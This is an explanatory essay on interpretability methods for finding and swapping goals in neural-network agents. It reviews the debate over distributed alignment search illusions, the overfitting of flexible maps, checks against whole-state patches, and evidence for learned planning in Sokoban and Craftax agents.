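Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in a real network, GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John giving milk to Mary, which the model has to complete with "Mary". The model uses the order of the two names to work out which one to repeat. The team used DAS to train one direction to carry this order in the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. This one has 3,072 hidden neurons, and a weight matrix reduces their activity to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of that activity can't affect anything later in the network. Earlier work had found that the layer 8 MLP contributed little to the task.

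They split each learned direction into a part that later components can read and a disconnected part. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so there they counted only what three important attention heads read. If a direction is genuine, patching along its readable part should have nearly the same effect as patching along the whole direction. The table shows what share of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average. The last column shows how often patching achieved its aim of making the model predict the wrong name.

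| Patch | Preference removed | Prediction changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its readable part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its readable part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, which provably cannot affect the output. Patching the whole MLP, which copies both parts in full, slightly strengthened the model's original answer. Makelov and colleagues also found that natural activations separated the two name orders more clearly along the disconnected part than along the other part. The residual direction passed the first test easily. It was also close to the direction to which the later heads are most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 expected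 for random directions.

Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences had new names, objects, places and templates. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they still found a direction there, and its effect was even stronger. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it. In an agent, DAS could therefore seem to find the goal in every MLP between the layer where the goal enters the residual stream and the layer that acts on it. The team recommends searching the residual stream instead, because all updates at a position must pass through it, and then checking by other means what the direction does.

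### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They apply the readable-part test to unit 3, the only unit that carries the input to the output in the small network. The output depends on twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so a direction along unit 3 alone has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a readable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the readable part changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect, so the test would classify unit 3 as an illusion even though the network uses it.

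The calculation is correct, but it uses the readable part at its original length, which is shorter than the length of 1 that the patch formula requires. Without rescaling, the calculation leaves 40% of the effect for the mixture of units 1 and 2, so the imitation scores higher than the original on the test. After rescaling, both directions keep their entire effect, and the test can't distinguish them. This happens because the small network's output reads only a single direction. In GPT-2 small, later layers read 768 dimensions of the MLP's activity, so the failure in the small network is only weak evidence about the 46.7% and the 13.5%.

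Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of these sentences right, but the patch changes its prediction only 4.2% of the time, which they consider a failure to find anything. They also distrust the continuous measure, because a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the model's preference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure, arguing that several components often contribute to one decision, so three components that each removed half of the preference would reliably reverse it.

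Their strongest objection is to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. A direction trained on one pair only has to produce one particular answer. It fits a causal model that always returns the source run's answer, and there is no reason to expect it to work for other facts. A goal direction trained on a single red run and a single blue run would have the same defect.

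The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues concede that learned directions will commonly include disconnected parts, and call this a simple fact about the geometry of representations. Makelov and colleagues concede that the roles in the small network are partly a matter of perspective, because rotating its three units makes the mixture the working unit. Wu and colleagues compare this to the computation x − x + x, which copies x in two different ways.

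The two groups still disagree about whether an MLP like the one in layer 8 contains two real signals about the names that cancel, or no signal that matters. Makelov and colleagues think cancellation is unlikely, since the signals would have to match almost perfectly and the effect persists with random weights. They admit that they have no definition of the true explanation, which they would need in order to call another explanation an illusion. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported example as evidence of latent causal structure. Someone who only wants to steer an agent can leave this question open. But two signals that always cancel seem hardly better than none for the claim that a site carries the agent's goal in ordinary runs, because the site would have no net effect on where the agent goes.

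### Flexible maps can fit any hypothesis

DAS searches only for directions, so it assumes that the network stores variables linearly. A goal might be stored nonlinearly, for instance along a curve, and a more flexible search could find it. The definition of causal abstraction allows such a search, since the experimenter may apply any reversible function to the activations before swapping part of the result.

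Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the test empty. Their theorem needs five assumptions:

- There are countably many possible inputs, as with texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always lead to different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough activations, in a suitable order, to match the variables of the algorithm.
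- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, for any such network and any algorithm that solves the task, there is a map that makes every swap produce the output the algorithm would give. Because each input produces different activations, the map can in effect identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer and set the activations to values that produce it. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

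The experiments went further than the theorem, because the maps also fitted networks that could not do the task. On the two-name sentences, a flexible map gave nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy in Pythia language models with random weights, and high accuracy in the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. In a small network that compares pairs of shapes, linear maps had matched the hypothesis well in early layers and badly in the third, which seemed to show where the variable was. Flexible maps matched it in every layer. A sufficiently flexible search for a goal to swap could therefore appear to find one in an agent that has never learned to pursue anything.

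In practice, one algorithm stayed at around 50% accuracy even with the flexible map, probably because the map was still too small. The flexible map for the two-name task also scored poorly on test sentences with names that were absent from training.

The theorem does not cover linear maps, so it gives no reason to dismiss ordinary DAS. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the linear map's score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as one would hope. But the score was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, and they suggest that the linear map may also have learned part of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the hypothesised variable. For example, a more expressive linear map could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether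 the verb was singular or plural.

A search restricted to directions may miss a goal that the network stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored that way in a pretrained large language model, though examples existed in small networks. *Parasite Features* points to growing evidence of more complicated representations and recommends using flexible maps when simple ones fail, with checks for spurious pathways. A failed linear search is therefore weaker evidence that a site holds no goal than it would be if all goals were stored linearly.

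### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the GPT-2 small experiment, copying just the learned residual direction changed the model's prediction in 74.8% of cases, while copying the whole residual stream changed it in 54.8%. This is strange because the whole stream includes that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain the difference with a result about how the effects of parts add up.

Write Δ for the difference between the source and base activations at a site, and w for how strongly the output responds to each activation there. To first order, which means treating the later layers as if they responded in a straight line, copying along a direction d has the effect

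e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ).

If a set of orthogonal directions spans the whole site, these effects add up to w·Δ, the effect of the whole-state patch. One direction's effect can therefore exceed that total only if the other effects add up to a negative number.

Suppose a site has two activations. Changing the cue from "red" to "blue" raises the first by 1 and doesn't change the second. The agent's preference for blue is the first activation plus twice the second. The direction with the largest effect lies between the axes of the two activations.

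| Patch | Change in first activation | Change in second activation | Shift towards blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Direction with the largest effect | 0.72 | 0.45 | 1.6 |
| Everything else | 0.28 | −0.45 | −0.6 |

The total effect of 1.0 splits into 1.6 from the highest-scoring direction and −0.6 from the rest of the state. The direction gains its extra 0.6 by moving the second activation, which the cue never moves. Patching the rest of the state as well would move that activation back. This is a milder form of what happens in the three-unit network. The purest version of the goal is the first activation alone, because the cue changes nothing else, and its effect is exactly 1.0. The higher score of 1.6 therefore doesn't mean that a direction represents the goal more purely.

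Cross-entropy pushes the search towards the 1.6, because the loss keeps falling as the right answer becomes more probable, even after the patch has matched the network's own effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen language models with up to 32 billion weights. They began with the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and each model's median was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that effect. They then trained from the same starting directions with a squared error that is smallest when the patch has the same effect as changing the input. The resulting patch's effect was typically within 3% of the effect of changing the input.

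A whole-state patch could understate the goal's effect if it also copies a second feature that pulls the output back. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked this on sentences where the source changed only the subject from singular to plural. DAS with cross-entropy still had a larger effect than the whole-state patch in all 84 combinations of model and task.

In six smaller models, they compared the two patches at 18,221 sites that the change of input could reach. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than the whole-state patch at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output although the whole-state patch had no significant positive effect, even when combined with a patch elsewhere in the layer. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the input. Much of the excess came from later positions attending more to the patched site, and holding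 attention at its base-run values removed 58% of it. When they used squared error to train DAS to match each site's whole-state effect, the learned effects stayed close to that target. Training it to match the effect of changing the whole input brought the excess back, since most single sites produce only part of that effect.

Their recommended check has three steps:

1. Measure the effect of a whole-state patch at the same site, either alone or as an addition to a patch of one other region, whichever is larger.
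2. Divide the learned effect by it, and put anything reliably above 1 down to the training objective.
3. If the whole-state effect is not reliably above zero, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also advise repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. In one example, they patched the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" using activations from a negative review. The effects below are multiples of the effect of changing the whole review.

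| Site | Learned effect | Whole-state effect | Ratio | Removed by holding attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | none | 88% |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

"Cherished" at layer 10 would look like a better place to find the sentiment than "sweet" at layer 8 if we judged only by the learned effects.

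The check measures the size of an effect but can't identify its mechanism. In the three-unit network, the imitation has the same effect as the whole-state patch, so it would pass. In GPT-2 small, patching the residual direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, yet the direction did well in all the tests that Makelov and colleagues gave it. An excess is a reason to discount the score, but it doesn't show that the direction is wrong.

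### Checking a learned goal subspace

In a goal swap, if the base and source rooms differ, a whole-state patch may bring in the source room's layout and send the agent to the wrong place. A good goal subspace should then beat the whole-state patch, because it changes the goal without changing the layout. Tanyel and Ayvaz mention a benchmark where the whole-state patch fails in this way because other attributes have to stay unchanged. The fair comparison uses pairs with the same room and different goals, where everything the whole-state patch copies belongs to the change of goal. The experimenter can then use pairs with different rooms to test whether the subspace carries a goal or a location. Both comparisons should use a continuous score as well as accuracy, since accuracy can't show that the subspace patch has a larger effect once both patches succeed every time.

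Held-out tests should cover goals as well as layouts, which means training on several goals and keeping one back. A subspace trained only on swaps between red and blue might encode a switch between two habits. If it failed on a new goal, the failure would be hard to interpret, because a single direction may not be able to represent a third goal. Failure after training on ten goals would suggest that the search had overfitted to those goals. Makelov and colleagues found that overfitting was a real concern when DAS trained on only a few names. Even if the subspace works on new cases, its effect can still be too large because of a shift that all cases share. On held-out templates of the two-name sentences, DAS with cross-entropy exceeded the whole-state effect in all 13 cases Tanyel and Ayvaz examined.

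Repeating the search on an agent with random weights shows how much the search can achieve by itself. A high score is strong evidence against the method, as it was for the flexible maps. A low score is weaker evidence in its favour, because a random agent has learned no routes from any site to the blue object, including the dormant ones a misleading direction would use. Randomising only the suspected component, as Makelov and colleagues did with the MLP, leaves those routes in place. If the search still finds a "goal" in that component, the original finding is little evidence of what the component learned.

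Restricting the map makes it more likely that passing these tests reflects the network rather than the map. A sensible order is to patch the whole state first, then one direction, then a few more, and to use a non-linear map only if the linear ones fail. Reporting the score at each step shows readers how much of the success depends on the map. Sutter and colleagues give no general rule for how much flexibility to allow, and leave the choice to each case.

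The last test is to repeat the search after excluding the directions it found. In the three-unit network, excluding the mixture still leaves unit 3, and patching unit 3 also changes the output from 1 to 5. Two directions at right angles then each produce the whole effect, so by the rule about adding parts, a third must cancel one of them. That third direction is the difference between units 1 and 2, and patching along it lowers the output by 4. In an agent, a second success could also mean that the site holds two copies of the goal, but then the effects of patching each copy should add up to the whole-state effect. If they add up to far more, at least one of the directions owes its effect to something that the whole-state patch undoes. Comparing the patched values with natural runs can identify which one. In the three-unit network it is the mixture, because patching it sets unit 2 to 2, a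 value that unit 2 never takes in a natural run, whereas unit 3 takes its patched value of 5 whenever the goal is blue.

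## Whether successful retargeting shows internal search

Suppose a goal swap passes every check so far: the patched agent walks to blue in many different rooms, the copied activations are natural, and no location or movement was copied along with the goal. Then it is reasonable to say the site carries the agent's goal, but the agent may still not be searching for a way to reach it. This matters because an agent that searches should cope with rooms and goals unlike those in its training, while one that relies on stored responses may not.

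### Retargeting without search

An agent that only reads moves from a lookup table can pass a goal-swap test. In a fixed 8×8 room where any square can be the goal, the table needs one row for each combination of position and goal, or 64 × 63 = 4,032 rows, and each row gives one move. Patching the goal changes which rows the agent reads, so it goes to the new goal from anywhere in the room without searching for a route.

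If any of the 64 squares can hold a wall, there are 2⁶⁴ layouts, or about 18 billion billion, and no network could store a table for all of them. But it could use a few simple rules that take the goal as an input, such as "go towards the goal, and turn left at a wall". A network with these rules would also reach the new goal after a swap in most rooms.

Some agents can even pursue new goals without searching. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, trained agents to explore environments without any reward. Such an agent learns two functions. B turns a place into a list of numbers, and F predicts where the agent will spend its time if it takes action a in situation s and then pursues the goal z. The agent picks the action with the largest value of

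F(s, a, z)·z.

An experimenter sends the agent to a place by setting z to B of that place. Subtracting B of other places from z makes the agent avoid them. Touati and Ollivier prove that, if training is perfect, the right z gives the best possible behaviour for any reward function. The agent does no planning when it acts, since it only scores each available action once. The planning in effect happens during training. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this training still requires values of z to train on. Real training is imperfect, and these agents tend to blur nearby rewards together.

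Copying z from a source run would be an ideal goal swap, because the agent has a single site for its goal and competently pursues almost any goal placed there. But a successful swap would not show that the agent searches internally.

### What search predicts and reflexes do not

Psychologists have long had a similar problem with rats. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) simulates two classic maze tasks. In one, the agent explores a maze and then learns that a certain square holds a reward. In the other, a barrier blocks its usual route to a reward. One of the paper's algorithms stores a successor representation, which records how much time the agent can expect to spend in each place, with later visits counting for less.

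Suppose these stored figures are 0.6 for blue and 0.1 for red if the agent goes left, and 0.2 for blue and 0.7 for red if it goes right. An agent that wants blue compares 0.6 with 0.2 and goes left. Changing its goal to red makes it compare 0.1 with 0.7, so it goes right. If a wall now blocks the right-hand corridor some way ahead, the stored 0.7 stays the same, so the agent still goes right and reaches a dead end.

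In the simulations, this algorithm found the shortest path to the new reward immediately but failed to take the detour, because it could correct its stored figures only by walking the affected routes again. An algorithm that worked out its route from a model of single steps took the detour. Russek and colleagues found no parameter settings that let the successor representation pass the detour test.

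| How the agent chooses | New goal in a familiar maze | New wall on the usual route | Extra time before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table with a goal column | fails | fails | no gain |
| Stored long-run predictions | succeeds | fails | no gain |
| Search while acting | succeeds | succeeds | gains, mostly on long routes |

Each column suggests a version of the goal swap that is harder to pass without search.

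Retargeting can also be tested on combinations of goal and environment that the agent never met in training. Suppose an agent is trained to fetch red in both open rooms and mazes, but blue only in open rooms. The experimenter then copies the activations for "blue" from an open-room run into a maze run. If the agent reaches blue, it isn't using a table with a row for each combination it met in training, though it could still be using general reflexes or stored predictions. A failure is informative only if the unpatched agent can fetch blue in that maze when asked.

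One test places the blue goal behind a wall, so that the agent has to start by moving away from it. An agent that reaches the goal cannot be relying on a reflex to always move closer. Luck is also unlikely if the route has five two-way forks, since an agent turning at random would get all five right only 3% of the time. But the agent may have learned to recognise common wall patterns. A better test uses pairs of mazes that differ only in the position of one distant wall, which reverses the correct first move. To get both right, the agent has to take that wall into account before it sets off.

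To test whether the patch copies a stored route, an experimenter can record the source run, move a wall, and only then patch the agent. The copied activations can't contain the new route, because it didn't exist when they were recorded. If the agent takes that route, it must have worked it out after the patch. This is good evidence against a stored route, but weaker evidence against reflexes if the agent can see the whole maze and trained on thousands of others, because moving a wall just gives it one more maze. The simulated agents of Russek and colleagues, by contrast, knew only one maze.

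The experimenter should also test the agent with the wall but no swap, and with the swap but no wall. If it succeeds in both tests but fails when the wall and swap are combined, the patch may have given its planning process inconsistent inputs. An agent with memory might also keep following its old plan, so failure in the combined test doesn't rule out search.

Some agents can stand still for a few steps before acting, which gives their network more time to compute. If a patched agent uses search, this should help it find long routes more than short ones. If it acts by reflex, it has no use for more computation, but the delay could still help by letting the patch spread through its memory. In that case, short routes should benefit about as much as long ones. Finding no improvement is only weak evidence against search, because a search may finish in the time the agent normally has, and many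 networks have a fixed number of layers and cannot use extra time.

### Goal-specific reflexes in Craftax

The experiments that transplanted weights between Craftax agents show how hard it is to tell reflexes from search in a real network. The full write-up, *Searching for Goals*, explains that the author chose Craftax because its long chains of achievements might encourage reasoning that could serve many goals. The agent is a transformer that takes a buffer of its recent observations as input and was trained for a billion steps.

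Probes of the activations did no better than probes of the raw observation, so the author concludes that the agent doesn't represent these goals explicitly. That conclusion seems too strong. When the observation is already enough to predict the answer, probes of the activations can do little better, even if the activations do contain a goal. A harder test would use only moments when similar observations led to different achievements.

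The failure of steering is more direct evidence, but it covers only the directions those probes learned.

The transplanted weights came from copies of the agent that had trained for another 50 million steps on rewards for tasks such as killing cows or building bridges across water, with a penalty on large changes to the weights. Transplanting 1% of the weights or less made the original agent as good as the copy at earning the new reward.

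The author considers two explanations. The transplanted weights might evaluate how good each action is for a given goal, so that changing them changes which goal the agent pursues. Or they might strengthen a direct association, such as between seeing coal and approaching it. The author favours the second explanation, and so describes the agent as having partly retargetable reflexes but no retargetable long-horizon reasoning.

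It is plausible that the agent acts on reflexes, but calling them "retargetable" may overstate the result. A retrained copy has had 50 million steps to learn how to kill cows more efficiently, so the transplant could carry new skill as well as a new preference. Long-horizon reasoning is also hard to rule out with these experiments. An agent that planned ahead and kept its objective in its weights might respond similarly to a transplant, because the changed weights could be the ones that score its plans. None of the tests blocked a route or gave the agent more time to think. The author calls the transplant results inconclusive on whether the agent has goal information that someone could use to control it.

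### Planning towards a fixed goal in Sokoban

Sokoban offers much better evidence of planning, in agents whose goal never changes. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of what its actions do. Its network has three layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move. The paper calls each pass a tick. Each layer's memory is a grid with the same shape as the board and 32 activations per square.

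Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. To look for plans, they trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer for each. These probes, unlike the ones in Craftax, did far better than probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, their predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

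The routes develop over several ticks. Some grow forward from a box and others backward from a target until they meet, and several can grow at once. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have cut it off from another box, and then switched to a longer route. When the team made the agent wait for five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks. The agent became able to solve more levels with extra time at about the same point in training as accurate plans appeared.

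The agent also planned on boards unlike any in its training. It planned routes on boards with five or six boxes, and on boards where the team had removed the agent. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the agent found another. When the team removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent took it in some levels but kept the old route in others. Bush and colleagues suggest that it may treat some plans as complete and stop searching. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the agent replans.

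### Editing the plan

To check that the plans matter, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route and tried to make the agent take the long one. In some levels the routes were for the agent to walk, and in others they were for it to push the last box along. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added the vector for a direction at the start of the long route until the agent had followed that direction. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. There were 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals.

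| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The figures are averages over five sets of probes, and results for the random sets varied widely. For the agent's route in layer 3, the random sets worked in 27.8% of levels on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, which is possible only if at least one set worked in more than two-thirds of the levels. Almost any disturbance on the short route may sometimes send the agent round the other way. The result for the box's route in layer 3 is more convincing, because random edits hardly ever worked there.

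Unlike goal swaps, these plan edits change only the agent's route. Its goal is still to get every box onto a target, and it succeeds. The team made the edits using directions from probes instead of activations from another run. They specified the start of the long route, and the agent filled in the rest. In the examples they show, the agent's decoded plan also changed to follow the new route, which an edit that only forced the next move would not explain.

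### Search in the weights

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a closely related Sokoban network computes its plans. They inspected all 96 channels in its three layers and found 59 that hold paths, mostly with separate channels for up, down, left and right. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

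The weights between these channels carry out the search roughly as follows:

1. The part of the network that reads the board starts short paths at the boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend each path by a square, forward or backward, and normally in a straight line. They add a turn when the path can't continue.
3. Signals from walls and targets stop the path.
4. If one end of a path turns out to be bad, negative activations spread along it and erase it.
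5. Where two directions compete on the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues liken the path-extending weights to a transition model, which predicts what each move leads to, and the activation strengths to a value function, which says how good a path is. Changing the channels for box movements made the agent take a chosen alternative action in 86.3% of cases. Changing the channels that track the agent's own path did so in only 53.2%, partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Showing a network of this kind the first observation ten times, to give it extra time, improved its solve rate by 4.7%.

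The paper presents the network as a mesa-optimiser, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense of the term. The case for search seems strong, although the network doesn't work like a textbook algorithm. It considers each box separately, and each layer has its own version of the plan. *Searching for Search* argues that possible search algorithms vary much more than the usual examples suggest, and that nobody has a clear account of what should count as search.

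It is less clear that the network represents its objective explicitly, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. Some of its channels mark where the targets are, but the rule that boxes belong on targets seems to be encoded in the weights that start and join the paths. Training also penalised every step, yet the activations that act as values don't record a path's length. The network tends to choose short paths because they reach the target first.

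Every Sokoban run has the same goal, so no source run can supply a different one, and *Searching for Goals* calls retargeting infeasible in this environment. Using a successful swap as the test for search would therefore miss one of the best-documented cases of search in a trained network. Search and a replaceable goal are separate properties. The agents that Touati and Ollivier trained have a replaceable goal but don't search, and the Sokoban agents seem to search without having a replaceable goal.

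The closest possible experiment would swap the position of a target. The base and source levels would have the same walls and boxes but one target in a different place, and the experimenter would copy the channels that mark targets from source to base. If the network searches, a path should grow backward from the copied position over several ticks, before the agent moves. The network rereads the board at every tick, so a second path would probably grow from the real target and compete with the first. As with the cheese, success would not show whether the agent had a new goal or a false belief. But it would show that the planning machinery can use a new endpoint, which the plan edits do not test.

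### One replaceable goal or many drives

Researchers disagree about the kind of agent that training is likely to produce. Some, like Wentworth, expect a general search process with a replaceable goal. Others expect many drives, each strengthened by training in particular situations. Shard theory, which grew out of online discussions of AI alignment, calls these drives shards. On this view, what looks like a single goal is the set of drives that the current situation activates. *Searching for Goals* describes its Craftax reflexes in these terms.

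If the goal is replaceable, one site should work for every goal the agent can pursue. A patched agent should do about as well as one given the same goal in the ordinary way, including in unfamiliar combinations of goal and room. If the agent instead has many drives, different goals should depend on different sites, and a swap should work best in situations like those in which training rewarded the source goal. The drive active in the base run may also keep pulling the agent back, as the cheese agent's drive toward the top-right corner did. One test is to choose the site using half of the goals and then try it on the other half, where a shared goal site should still work but sites for individual drives should not.

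Even an agent with a general search process might be hard to retarget if, like Stockfish, it relies on shortcuts that suit only one goal. If a patch changes only the goal, the agent might reach blue after many wasted steps, because its shortcuts still favour routes to red. Extra time should then help the patched agent more than it helps one that was told to fetch blue. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth suggests that a general search process could generate new shortcuts for each goal. If so, the two agents should perform similarly.

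A search may also call itself to solve smaller problems, such as fetching a key to open a door. Wentworth therefore proposes changing only the outermost goal and letting the search set its own subgoals. If an experimenter patches a subgoal by mistake, the agent may walk to the blue object and then go back to what it was doing. A test that ended as soon as the agent touched the blue object would count this as a success, so the test should keep running for a while afterward.

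Unnecessary detours don't settle the disagreement either. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested collected a key and opened a door in every run that required it, but it sometimes fetched the key when there was no door. It might have a drive towards keys, or it might be searching with a stored subgoal that is usually useful. A swap could help distinguish these explanations if someone found a site where patching reliably changes where the model goes. If keys are never useful for the new goal, a model that searches should stop fetching them, at least once it has had time to re-evaluate the stored subgoal, whereas a model with a separate drive would keep fetching them.
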